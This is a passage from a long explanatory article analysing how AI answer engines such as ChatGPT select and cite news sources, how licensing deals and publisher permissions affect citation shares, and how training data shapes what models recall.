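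Together, the page features the researchers measured explained 2.8% of the differences in how often ChatGPT cited pages from the same site. How often its search retrieved those pages and how high it ranked them explained 32%. Some of this link is inevitable, since ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved. The search ranks pages more by meaning than by exact words, but Chen and Koudas conclude that the ranking mostly "reflects signals we do not observe".

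A high rank doesn't guarantee that a source is up to date. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, appears not to have updated any article since April 24, 2026. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review in August. The paper cites an estimate that AI systems had nonetheless cited Grokipedia pages about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

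After the search ranks the pages, the model works from short extracts and sometimes opens a page to read more. Jiang and colleagues found that about 17% of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of those from uncited pages. A long extract may give the model enough to write from, though the researchers don't claim that length causes citation. If it does, a newspaper that shows crawlers only two sentences of an article is at a disadvantage even when the search finds the article.

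In the home internet study, 46% of the brands that ChatGPT brought up unprompted were not named on any cited page. Citation share is therefore a better measure of who gets credit than of who shaped the answer. Readers may also overlook the links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported that OpenAI sometimes moved the "Sources" button into a menu in August 2026.

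### How permission alone can create a gap

For a question that triggers a search, a page's chance of a citation is roughly the product of four probabilities:

P(cited) = P(permitted) × P(found | permitted) × P(ranked high | found) × P(cited | ranked high)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance that the search finds a page, given that the system may use it. The formula is slightly too strict because it gives low-ranked pages no chance of being cited, and ChatGPT occasionally cites them.

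Two hypothetical newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Herald*, cover the same events equally well. The *Courier* has a contract that gives an answer engine access to all its articles. The *Herald* has no contract and keeps three-quarters of its articles behind a paywall. The engine treats every article it can access the same way.

| Invented probabilities | *Courier* | *Herald* |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 1.00 | 0.25 |
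| Found, if permitted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ranked high, if found | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cited, if ranked high | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cited overall | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Across 1,000 questions that both papers have covered, the licensed *Courier* gets 120 citations and the *Herald* gets 30. This fourfold difference comes entirely from access, though someone who counted only the links might suspect favouritism.

Competition can widen the gap further. Suppose the *Courier*'s chance of ranking high rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when the *Herald*'s article is missing, which happens for 750 of the 1,000 questions. The *Courier* then gets 30 citations from the questions where both papers are available and 108 from the rest. Its total of 138 is 4.6 times the *Herald*'s 30.

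Small advantages also multiply. If a contract raised each of the four probabilities by 10%, the paper would get 46% more citations. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a gap of about that size, 48% per page, between OpenAI's partners and other publishers. A contract could help at any stage, whether or not the AI company deliberately favors its partners. The possibilities below are hypothetical.

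| Stage | How a contract could help without any preference | What a deliberate preference could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the queries | Training on the archive makes the paper's name more familiar to the model, which adds it to searches | The company instructs the model to search partners' sites |
| Permission | The contract opens paywalled articles | The company leaves other publishers out of its index |
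| Finding | A feed delivers each article within minutes | The company refreshes partners' pages more often |
| Ranking | Full text matches more queries than a short preview does | The company raises partners' scores |
| Citing | Longer extracts give the model more to write from | The model links to the partner when two pages support the same sentence |

A researcher would need the list of pages the search retrieved, as well as the final links, to tell which stage the "priority placement" in OpenAI's leaked slides affected, if any.

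### How concentrated the citations are

The concentration index (HHI) summarizes the spread of links by adding up each source's squared share. Suppose an answer engine gives 100 links in answers about the tram vote, with 50 to the newspaper, 30 to the television station and 10 each to the council and a blogger. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.36. Four equal sources would give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal sources that would produce the same index, here about 2.8.

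*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 in which people compared answers from two AI search models side by side. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to the 20 outlets they cited most. The equivalent share was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

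The published shares are enough to estimate the HHI, which Yang didn't calculate. For OpenAI, it is about 0.08, the same as if 12 or 13 outlets had split the citations equally, although its models cited 707 outlets. Reuters, with 22.8% of the citations, and the Associated Press, with 12.2%, account for most of that figure. For Google and Perplexity, the index was about 0.01 or less, so OpenAI's news citations were at least six times as concentrated as either competitor's.

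Yang also reports a liberal bias, measuring an outlet's leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its articles on Twitter. Centrist outlets received most citations, from 73% for Perplexity to 85% for OpenAI. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3%, and right-leaning outlets no more than 1.2% from any company. The figures therefore show a near absence of right-leaning outlets more clearly than a dominance of left-leaning ones. The data can't show whether right-leaning outlets were missing from the search results or the models found them but didn't cite them.

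The answer engines also rarely cited outlets with low quality ratings. Of their citations to rated outlets, about 90% of Perplexity's and 96% of OpenAI's went to high-quality ones. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users showed no significant preference for better sources or for either political leaning. They preferred longer answers. With so few poor sources, a modest preference for quality would have been hard to detect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect users to push AI companies towards better sources by switching products.

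*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Yang. The researchers put 55,936 queries to six answer engines and to Google and Bing. The answer engines gave 4.3 links per response on average, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary search, but spread their links across websites slightly more evenly. Of all the websites in the results, 37% appeared only in the answer engines. Some of these may have been on Google's second page, which the researchers didn't collect.

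The two results are compatible because Yang counted only news sites, while Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website. An answer engine can spread its links across thousands of shops, clinics and fan sites and still rely on two agencies for news. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured Reuters and AP more than Google or Bing did. Each reader sees only about four links, even if the engine draws on many websites overall.

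### Why the same question gets different sources

A single test of a chatbot is weak evidence of which sources it normally uses. When Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question 20 times, more than 40% of the pages it considered appeared in only one run, and fewer than 10% appeared in 14 or more. The websites were somewhat more stable than the pages, so a newspaper might appear regularly while a given article from it appeared in only some runs.

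The API can behave very differently from the public product. In *Sources of Truth*, GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 websites through the API in the entire audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Google's model and its AI Overviews were much closer, at 457 and 468. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with its API on prompts from a test of social bias. Of all the web addresses cited, 72% appeared in the chat interface's answers and 31% in the API's, so only about 3% appeared in both.

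This weakens some of the evidence on ranking, because Chen and Koudas used the API and a small model. They found that ChatGPT rarely cited pages below tenth place. On the ChatGPT website, Jiang and colleagues found citation rates of 19% to 24% even for pages beyond fifteenth place, though they also counted supporting pages as citations. Position probably matters on both the API and the website, but the exact percentages from one don't apply to the other.

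The sources an answer engine cites also change over time. Chen and Koudas reported that the pages ChatGPT cited most from a given website in one fortnight were often not the ones it cited most ten weeks later. Sometimes the change is abrupt. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady.

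### The change of August 8, 2026

On August 8, 2026, several companies that track chatbots saw ChatGPT's searches change overnight. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) compared answers to 266,182 identical prompts from the weeks before and after. The number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The share of its queries restricted to one website, using the "site:" operator, rose from 0.2% to 18%. For the tram vote, such a query might search only the council's website.

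Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was updating GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users to be "more reliable with facts" (Willison, 2026, *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*). The announcement was vague, and Willison, an independent software developer, could only infer the connection from the timing.

The search-marketing firm Dejan (2026) saw no such change. None of the 371 queries it captured through OpenAI's API on August 8 used the "site:" operator, and the share for the whole month was 0.14%. Dejan suggests that the difference could come from the interface, the wording of the prompts or the mix of topics. It could also come from the model, since all of Dejan's August tests used GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's announcement concerned GPT-5.6. In Dejan's records, two earlier versions used "site:" in more than 5% of queries, compared with 0.15% for GPT-5.5.

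Searchable acknowledges that OpenAI may have begun to display more of the research ChatGPT was already doing. That could explain the longer lists of pages and the new queries, which both come from a panel beside the answer. But it can't explain why the average number of links within answers rose from 0.49 to 0.82, so at least part of the change was real.

Companies' own websites gained most from the new links, while the share going to editorial sites, largely consumer and review media, fell by 60%. The total number of links grew by 68%, so these editorial sites ended up with about a third fewer links than before. Regulators' pages made up a much larger share of those ChatGPT consulted, and the share for the US Food and Drug Administration's site rose more than fivefold. In October, Southern also reported that government health and research sites were climbing ChatGPT's citation rankings while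 sites that explain such material were falling.

Searchable also calculated the concentration index for the competitors that ChatGPT cited in answers about each of 930 brands. The average number of competitors rose from 29 to 35, but the leading company still took a larger share of the links. The index rose from 0.102 to 0.117, which is like going from almost ten equal competitors to between eight and nine. These prompts were mostly about products, so the effect on news could be different.

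Reddit fared worst. Its share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% in the three weeks before August 8 to 0.52% in the days after August 14, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), which used data from the tracking company Promptwatch. Promptwatch said it could not rule out a fault in its data collection, but Searchable, which tracks ChatGPT separately, also saw the drop.

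The four probabilities help narrow down the cause. ChatGPT's searches mentioned Reddit only 25% less often than before, but the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. The model was still searching for Reddit, so the pages were probably being lost between the search and the model. Searchable concludes that ChatGPT had lost access, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish that from a filter inside OpenAI that removed Reddit pages from the results.

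Something similar had happened in September 2025, when Reddit's share fell from about 10% to about 2%. According to a popular explanation that Klonick and DiResta recount, Google had stopped letting automated tools collect 100 search results at once, so ChatGPT's suppliers no longer saw the lower-ranked Reddit pages. The analytics company Semrush doubted that this explained the whole drop. OpenAI gave no public explanation in either case. Reddit's share fell even though it has a licensing deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million.

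## Whether a deal changes which sources are cited

Reddit lost most of its ChatGPT citations while it had a licensing deal with OpenAI, so a deal doesn't guarantee citations. On average, though, licensed news publishers get more ChatGPT citations than unlicensed ones. The licensing premium is the number of extra citations that licensed publishers receive compared with similar unlicensed ones, but similar unlicensed publishers are hard to find.

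OpenAI's partners are mostly large, well-known publishers, which ChatGPT would probably cite often even without a contract. BuzzStream, a company that sells software for media outreach, analysed about four million citations for *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* and found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. That share may not reflect favouritism, because seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole dataset, which also covered Google's AI products, were OpenAI partners.

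An early test had the same weakness. The day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, a journalist at the Poynter Institute asked it about news in Florida and the presidential election. Only 32 of the first 100 links went to sites without OpenAI deals (Poynter, 2024). An OpenAI executive had just said that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries". The result doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, because some of the obvious alternatives may have been missing for legal reasons. Two large Florida newspapers were suing OpenAI, and in one reply ChatGPT said it couldn't give excerpts from one of them because of the legal proceedings.

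Because a researcher can't observe the same newspaper with and without a contract on the same day, they can instead compare how often it is cited across different products, AI companies or dates. If ChatGPT cites a German newspaper far more often than Gemini does, the newspaper's fame alone can't explain the difference, because it is equally famous whichever chatbot people use.

### ChatGPT's website and its API

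*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compares ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, which programmers use to build the company's models into their own products. The researchers, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, put news questions to both and collected more than 24,000 answers in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Some questions just asked for news, and others asked for a broad mix of sources.

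Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Die Welt* and *Bild*, signed a deal with OpenAI on December 13, 2023, that covered current news as well as training, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). Welt.de and bild.de together received about 13% of all references on ChatGPT's website, but only 2% through the API. Welt.de was the most-cited source on the website and bild.de the fifth, while in the API's answers they ranked 61st and 158th, The Decoder reports.

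The contrast is informative because the two newspapers had the same reporters, readers and reputation in both tests, and OpenAI supplied both products. OpenAI's deal announcements mostly describe how articles will appear in ChatGPT, so the API may be close to the same system without the display terms. The contracts are confidential, though, and some could cover the API too.

The website also favoured well-known German news sources in general, including ones that OpenAI doesn't pay. Public broadcasters, with which OpenAI has announced no deal, received 34.6% of references on the website and 12.2% through the API. The API relied more on Wikipedia, which received almost 15% of its citations, and on specialist sites such as a newspaper for the skilled trades.

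The broadcasters provide a rough baseline for any general tendency to cite big news brands. Their share was 2.8 times as large on the website as in the API, while Springer's was 6.5 times as large. Dividing 6.5 by 2.8 leaves Springer with an advantage of about 2.3 times that this tendency doesn't explain. Because the 2% is rounded, the true result could be a little under 2 or a little over 3. The calculation also assumes that a public broadcaster is a fair stand-in for a commercial newspaper, which is debatable.

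The website and the API could also use different search suppliers. When ChatGPT switched its main supplier between repeated runs of the same question, the overlap in cited websites was 42% lower than when it didn't switch, according to an analysis reported by Search Engine Land. Two products with different suppliers would therefore cite different sites even if OpenAI had never signed a contract. The website and the API may also differ in model version and hidden instructions, and OpenAI hasn't explained the gap.

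Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues report that licensed outlets appeared more often on the website, but they found no clear or consistent pattern for traditional journalism as a whole. The mix of sources also changed from week to week. Asking for more variety nearly doubled the number of sites cited on the website, but some of the additions were partisan outlets, a site from the Pravda network and addresses that don't exist. Springer's papers lean conservative, yet the average political leaning of the outlets ChatGPT cited stayed close to that of the German public.

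### Welt.de on five systems

A second German study, *Meinungsbildung im Wandel*, compared how competing companies' AI models select news sources. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published it in July 2026. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity for the day's developments in politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. They collected 4,811 citations from 675 prompts, according to Fink & Fuchs' *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by a German communications agency.

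Welt.de received 382 citations, more than any other site. In ChatGPT's answers, it appeared more often than the other nine sites in the top ten combined. It accounted for at most 49% of ChatGPT's 777 citations, and slightly less if some of the 382 came from other systems. These counts are approximate, because the five totals that Fink & Fuchs list add up to about 4,570, 5% short of the stated 4,811, but an error of that size wouldn't change the finding.

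ChatGPT was the only one of the five systems that cited Welt.de most often. Google AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Tagesschau most, Claude cited ZDFheute, and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. All three outlets belong to public broadcasters and are free to read. WinFuture's *Daten-Flutung* (2026), a German technology site's report on the study, connects ChatGPT's frequent citation of Welt.de to the Springer deal. The think tank itself suggested only that the deal may be one factor.

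The deal is a plausible explanation, partly because it may let ChatGPT read more of Welt.de than competitors stopped by the paywall, and so cite it more often. Under the deal, ChatGPT's summaries can include material from Springer stories that readers would otherwise need a subscription to see, according to *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

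The two German studies are better evidence together than either is alone. Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's own API all cited Welt.de much less than OpenAI's website did. The API result can't be explained by differences between AI companies, and the Gemini and Perplexity results can't be explained by differences between OpenAI's website and its API. But both studies depend on a single media group. If ChatGPT's search ranks Welt.de's pages highly for a reason unrelated to the contract, such as how the site writes its headlines, both studies would show the same pattern, and it would look like an effect of the contract.

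### The *Guardian* and the BBC

The British evidence fits the licensing explanation less well. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) describes a test of 100 news queries on four AI tools in October and November 2025. The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, more than any other outlet. It had signed a deal with OpenAI about eight months earlier, on February 14, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

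Gemini, however, used the *Guardian* in 53% of its answers. With only 100 queries, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so this measure doesn't reliably distinguish the two systems. The newspaper made up a larger share of Gemini's publisher citations (37%) than of ChatGPT's (27%), Tobitt reports.

When IPPR ran its test, no announced deal gave Google the *Guardian*'s articles for Gemini. As late as March 2026, BuzzStream counted the Associated Press as Google's only confirmed data partner, compared with 17 for OpenAI. Any such count depends partly on how a partner is defined, because Google had earlier paid publishers for Google News Showcase. Still, Gemini seems to have cited the *Guardian* about as heavily as ChatGPT did, without the kind of contract OpenAI had.

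The *Guardian* was also prominent before it signed. *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus* (Vogler, Udris et al., 2025) cites a study of the 2024 British election in which the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the BBC were already among the main sources for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The newspaper is large, well known and free to read. By the time of IPPR's test, it also had less competition on two of the four tools, ChatGPT and Gemini, because neither cited the BBC.

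The BBC's results match what it was able to refuse at the time.

| System | Answers using the BBC | The BBC's position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | It refused permission, and OpenAI says it respects that choice |
| Gemini | 0% | It could opt out without affecting its place in Google Search |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | It couldn't opt out without affecting its place in Google Search |
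| Perplexity | 36% | It had blocked Perplexity's crawler, but its pages still appeared |

The most useful comparison is between the two Google products, because the company, the broadcaster and the news were the same. One cited the BBC in more than half of its answers, and the other never did. The obvious explanation is a difference in permission, although Google produced AI Overviews for only 61 of the 100 queries. The effect is also far larger than any licensing premium researchers have measured. An answer engine's sources may therefore change more when a publisher refuses access than when an AI company pays for it.

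Some licensed newspapers rarely appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The *Sun* appeared in 1% of them, even though the questions included celebrity news and sport, which it covers heavily. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the *Sun* among the publications the contract covers. Reuters was ChatGPT's second most-used source, although in late 2024 Poynter had listed it as a partner of Meta and Microsoft but not of OpenAI. If OpenAI gives its partners any general priority, it wasn't enough to get the *Sun* used often.

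In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it was the only major AI company partnered with leading British publishers. It said that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question" and that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News to keep their content out. This confirms why the BBC was missing, but not whether ChatGPT would choose the *Guardian* over an equally relevant article from a newspaper without a contract.

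### The data from June 2026

The largest dataset comes from OtterlyAI, which sells tools for monitoring AI search, and PressRanger, which sells tools for pitching stories to journalists. Both companies have an interest in the subject. Their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms in June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher websites.

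On ChatGPT, cited news pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations each, and those from unlicensed publishers averaged 6.9, which gives the headline gap of 48%. Averaging over cited pages stops a publisher from looking favoured just because it has a huge website, but it doesn't correct for how well known the publisher is.

A publisher's fame might have a large effect on how often Microsoft's Copilot cites it. Publishers licensed by OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity each got 61% to 85% more citations per page on Copilot than unlicensed publishers did, though Microsoft has no obvious reason to reward a newspaper for signing with Amazon. OtterlyAI and PressRanger conclude that Copilot favours large publishers, which AI companies tend to sign. A gap bigger than ChatGPT's 48% can therefore arise without the platform's owner favouring its own partners.

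Publishers that signed only with OpenAI allow a better comparison. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT, and 45% more on the other platforms. Suppose that three things multiply together to determine a page's citations:

citations per page = publisher's general appeal × platform's usual level × effect of the deal

Comparing licensed with unlicensed pages on one platform cancels the platform's usual level. Dividing ChatGPT's result by the result elsewhere then cancels the publishers' general appeal, leaving the effect of the deal:

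2.12 / 1.45 ≈ 1.46

On ChatGPT, these publishers got about 46% more citations per page than their popularity on other platforms would predict. The calculation removes the effect of anything that helps a publisher about equally on every platform, such as a famous name, good reporting or a well-built website.

Comparing ChatGPT with other platforms doesn't control for anything ChatGPT gives more weight to than they do. For example, English-language publications received 88.7% of all citations to licensed publishers. If ChatGPT searches in English more often than its competitors, it would favour OpenAI's partners even without the contracts. OpenAI may also have chosen to sign publishers that its users were already asking about. Even if the whole 46% does come from the deals, we can't tell from it whether OpenAI ranks its partners higher or simply has permission to use more of their text.

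The same calculation finds no advantage specific to ChatGPT for OpenAI's partners as a whole, including the many that also signed with other companies. These partners averaged 10.7 citations per page across all seven platforms, and 57.9% of their citations came from ChatGPT. Excluding ChatGPT leaves about 11.5 citations per page on the other six platforms, compared with about 7.5 for unlicensed publishers. The partners' advantage on those six is therefore about 53%, slightly more than the 48% on ChatGPT.

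This estimate relies on rounded figures and on counting a page once for each platform that cites it, as OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe doing. Copilot's tendency to cite large publishers may also raise the figure for the other platforms. Even so, the headline 48% is poor evidence that ChatGPT treats OpenAI's partners specially. The case for special treatment depends on the publishers that signed only with OpenAI, which may be a small and unusual group because most large publishers signed with several companies.

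Citations per page can also make a deal look harmful when it has increased a newspaper's total citations. Suppose ChatGPT cites 100 of a newspaper's open articles ten times each. The newspaper then signs a deal that opens its paywalled archive, and ChatGPT cites another 100 articles twice each. The newspaper's total rises from 1,000 citations to 1,200, but its average falls from ten per page to six.

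OpenAI's licensing deals may be changing which sources ChatGPT cites. Unlicensed publishers received 32.4% of their citations from ChatGPT, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's partners. The advantage per page was no larger on ChatGPT than on other platforms, so the difference must come from the number of pages cited. For every 100 partner pages that the other platforms cited, ChatGPT cited about 155, compared with about 52 for unlicensed publishers. Access to more articles would produce this threefold gap, but so could a different mix of publishers. The most-cited unlicensed sites include German ones such as Finanztip, and in German-speaking countries Perplexity cites licensed publishers more than ChatGPT does.

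OtterlyAI and PressRanger also compared each licensed publisher with unlicensed ones that had a similar number of citations, and they describe their results as an association rather than a cause. Abu-Fadel objects that they haven't published how they chose the comparable publishers. Best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews made up 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1%. A citation advantage for TechRadar's software reviews might not extend to local news reports.

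### Deals with no visible premium

Google's partners were cited slightly less often per page on AI Overviews than comparable unlicensed publishers, and Perplexity's partners did about as well on Perplexity as unlicensed publishers. Comparing platforms gives a similar result. Publishers that signed only with Perplexity did 6 percentage points better there than elsewhere, and those that signed only with Google gained nothing on Google's platforms. Publishers that signed only with OpenAI did 67 points better there than elsewhere.

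Signing a contract therefore doesn't seem to raise citations by itself, and the effect probably depends on what the contract covers. Google can already read the open web through its search crawler, so a deal may give it few pages it couldn't use before. Its recent agreements with publishers are also often modest. OpenAI started without its own search engine and faced more blocks and lawsuits from publishers, so permission was probably worth more to it.

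A deal could also influence answers without producing any links. AP supplies Gemini with a real-time feed, but AP appeared in none of the Gemini results BuzzStream collected. The sample may have contained few questions that needed the feed. Gemini might also use the feed for a score or an election count without linking to AP, and counting citations would then miss the deal's effect.

### Four explanations for the gap

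If OpenAI's partners do get more ChatGPT citations than similar publishers, the main possible explanations are that OpenAI ranks them higher, has permission to use more of their articles, receives those articles in a better form, or signed publishers that ChatGPT already cited more often.

Permission is the best-supported explanation for why a deal might change which sources are cited, mainly because of the BBC's results. Springer's deal includes stories behind its paywall, and News Corp's deal permits OpenAI to display articles in response to users' questions. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Poynter in 2024 that it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT linked mostly to partners, since the deals let OpenAI show their news without attracting more lawsuits.

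The evidence on whether deals change the form in which articles reach the model is weaker, and most of it shows no effect. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports on 1,249 ChatGPT answers that the search consultancy Resoneo collected in July 2026. Resoneo found no difference between licensed and unlicensed sites in the format, length or freshness of the text that the model received from OpenAI's own search index, labelled "labrador" internally. Small Italian publishers came through the same system as Reuters and the *Guardian*, according to Relevant Audience's *Research finds ChatGPT's own search index gives licensed publishers no advantage*.

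*OpenAI-Partnerpipeline* (2026), an October blog post by the German IT consultancy ctsd, claims the opposite. It describes a separate channel that supplies ChatGPT with prepared summaries of partners' articles instead of the raw text, but attributes this only to unnamed "current reports". OpenAI could have changed its system after July. For now, Resoneo's measurements deserve much more weight, even though OpenAI has never confirmed what the labels mean.

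Resoneo's result does not rule out favouritism in ranking, because ChatGPT's search could deliver every article in the same format and still put partners' articles at the top. OpenAI offered "priority placement" in leaked 2024 slides, and an OpenAI executive later denied only that partners would get higher priority automatically. No published study has shown ChatGPT passing over a more relevant page in favour of a partner's.

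For breaking news, only some of ChatGPT's search results come from OpenAI's own index. Resoneo (2026) found that for free users this index supplied essentially all the results for stable facts, local businesses and products, but half the results for questions whose answers change within the day came from Google. Google has no reason to rank pages according to OpenAI's contracts, so any preference for licensed publishers in OpenAI's index would affect only the other half, unless ChatGPT reorders the combined list. When a resident asks about last night's vote, Google's ranking may largely determine which sources are listed.

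Prior fame clearly explains part of the gap. It explains well why Gemini cites the *Guardian* about as much as ChatGPT does, and why Copilot favours large publishers regardless of who signed them. It can't easily explain why ChatGPT's website cites Welt.de far more than its API or the other four systems do.

### A test based on signing dates

As with clicks, comparing a newspaper's citations before and after it signs a deal would separate fame from the other explanations, because signing doesn't suddenly make a newspaper famous. A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same news questions every day for some months before and after the signing, and also track citations of a similar newspaper that didn't sign. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

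Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen to citations once the deal takes effect |
|---|---|
| Prior fame | No change compared with the similar newspaper |
| Permission | A rise mainly for articles that were paywalled or blocked |
| Better delivery | A rise mainly in the first minutes or hours after publication, or when ChatGPT receives longer extracts |
| Preference in ranking | A rise even for articles that were already open, in the same form and at the same speed |

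Several deals have dates that a researcher could use to compare citations before and after. OpenAI announced its deal with *Le Figaro* on November 18, 2026, in *Le Groupe Figaro and OpenAI partner to bring Le Figaro journalism to ChatGPT*. Brazil's Folha sued OpenAI but later signed a commercial agreement with it, which Tobitt (2026) reported in June in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Folha would suit a study of the effect of permission, since OpenAI had a legal reason to be careful with its articles before the agreement. *Le Figaro* would be better for detecting a preference for partners, if the researcher looks at articles that were free to read both before and after the deal.

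Changes of ownership may also help show whether deals affect citations. The *Telegraph* appeared in only 4% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test, and Axel Springer has since bought it. If Springer's agreement with OpenAI extends to the *Telegraph*, the newspaper's citations should rise. When a deal expires, researchers could check whether the publisher's citations fall.

The researcher would have to allow for changes that affect every publisher, such as the one on August 8. Suppose *Le Figaro* appeared in 40 of every 1,000 French news answers before its deal and 70 afterwards, while the similar newspaper went from 40 to 50. *Le Figaro*'s citations grew by a factor of 1.75 and the other paper's by 1.25, so the deal might account for a factor of 1.4. Repeating the questions on Gemini would show whether the extra growth came from an unusually popular run of *Le Figaro* stories instead.

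It would be safer to date a deal's effect from the first day ChatGPT quotes articles it previously couldn't read than from the announcement. GEDI's project with OpenAI still hadn't started two months after the companies signed, so a researcher who expected an immediate jump in citations would have found none.

The sample would also have to be large. With only 1,000 answers from before the deal and 1,000 from after, chance could easily produce a 1.4-fold difference. That would be unlikely with 12,000 answers from each period, if the answers were reasonably independent. The Hamburg researchers collected about that total, 24,000 answers, in five weeks.

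## How training and retrieved text change what a model says

To find out whether a publisher's reporting changed what a chatbot wrote, researchers have to change what the model trains on or retrieves and see whether its answers change, because counting citations can't show this.

### What models remember from books

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied the effect of Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer posted online for training language models. They tested several models on 12,916 books, about half of them in the collection. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, removed a name from each passage and asked the models to fill it in. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the missing name is "Grover". People who haven't read a book almost never fill in the name correctly.

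Jia and Nagaraj used publication years to estimate how a book's inclusion in Books3 affects a model's score. Directly comparing books inside and outside the collection would be misleading, because popular books may be more likely to be pirated and are also quoted all over the web. Books3 has many books from the 2010s but few from later years, so a book's year helps predict whether it is included. Jia and Nagaraj assume that, after accounting for popularity, the year affects the score only through inclusion in Books3.

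On that assumption, a book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3. The relative gains were much larger, at 23% and 21%, because the models got only about one name in nine right on average. Claude, Gemini and a larger Llama model had relative gains of 7% to 9%, and the smallest Llama model had none.

The assumption about dates is questionable because GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in 2021, would do badly on a novel from 2022 whether or not anyone had pirated it. That could make Books3 look more important than it was, though most of the books tested were much older.

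The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because a model can learn the plot of a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations, but can learn little about an obscure one without training on the book itself. If the same is true of news, a newspaper's archive adds most to a model's memory on stories no other newspaper covered. A forty-year record of one city's council meetings would then add more new facts than another account of a presidential election.

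Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in names measures memorization and reveals "almost nothing" about whether a model translates, drafts or summarizes well. He is right that the result shouldn't be used to price books by how much they improve a chatbot in general. But what a chatbot can state as fact without searching depends a good deal on recall.

A paywall doesn't necessarily keep a book out of a model's memory either. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. GPT-4o recognised paywalled text with a score of 82%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The sample is small, and Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, heads the publisher.

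### What a model loses without newspapers

Norway's government wanted to know how much authors and publishers contribute to AI, so it could design a compensation scheme. Its National Library had digitised almost all Norwegian books and about 85% of the country's newspapers. With the rights holders' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, some with this material and some without, and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024).

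| Text added to the basic training data | Words added | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

The models in the table also had 10,000 more training steps than the basic model, so part of the gain from newspapers could come from the extra training. But the fiction model had just as many extra steps and got slightly worse, so the kind of text mattered too. A model that trained on all the protected material from the start scored 6.73% higher than the basic model with the same number of steps.

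These averages include translation, grammar and sentiment as well as knowledge. The advantage also shrank when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained on a lot of mostly English text. Of the four main models, the one that ranked first on world knowledge had started from Mistral, and its further training in Norway did not include the publishers' texts. But Mistral's training data is secret and may have included some of the same newspapers.

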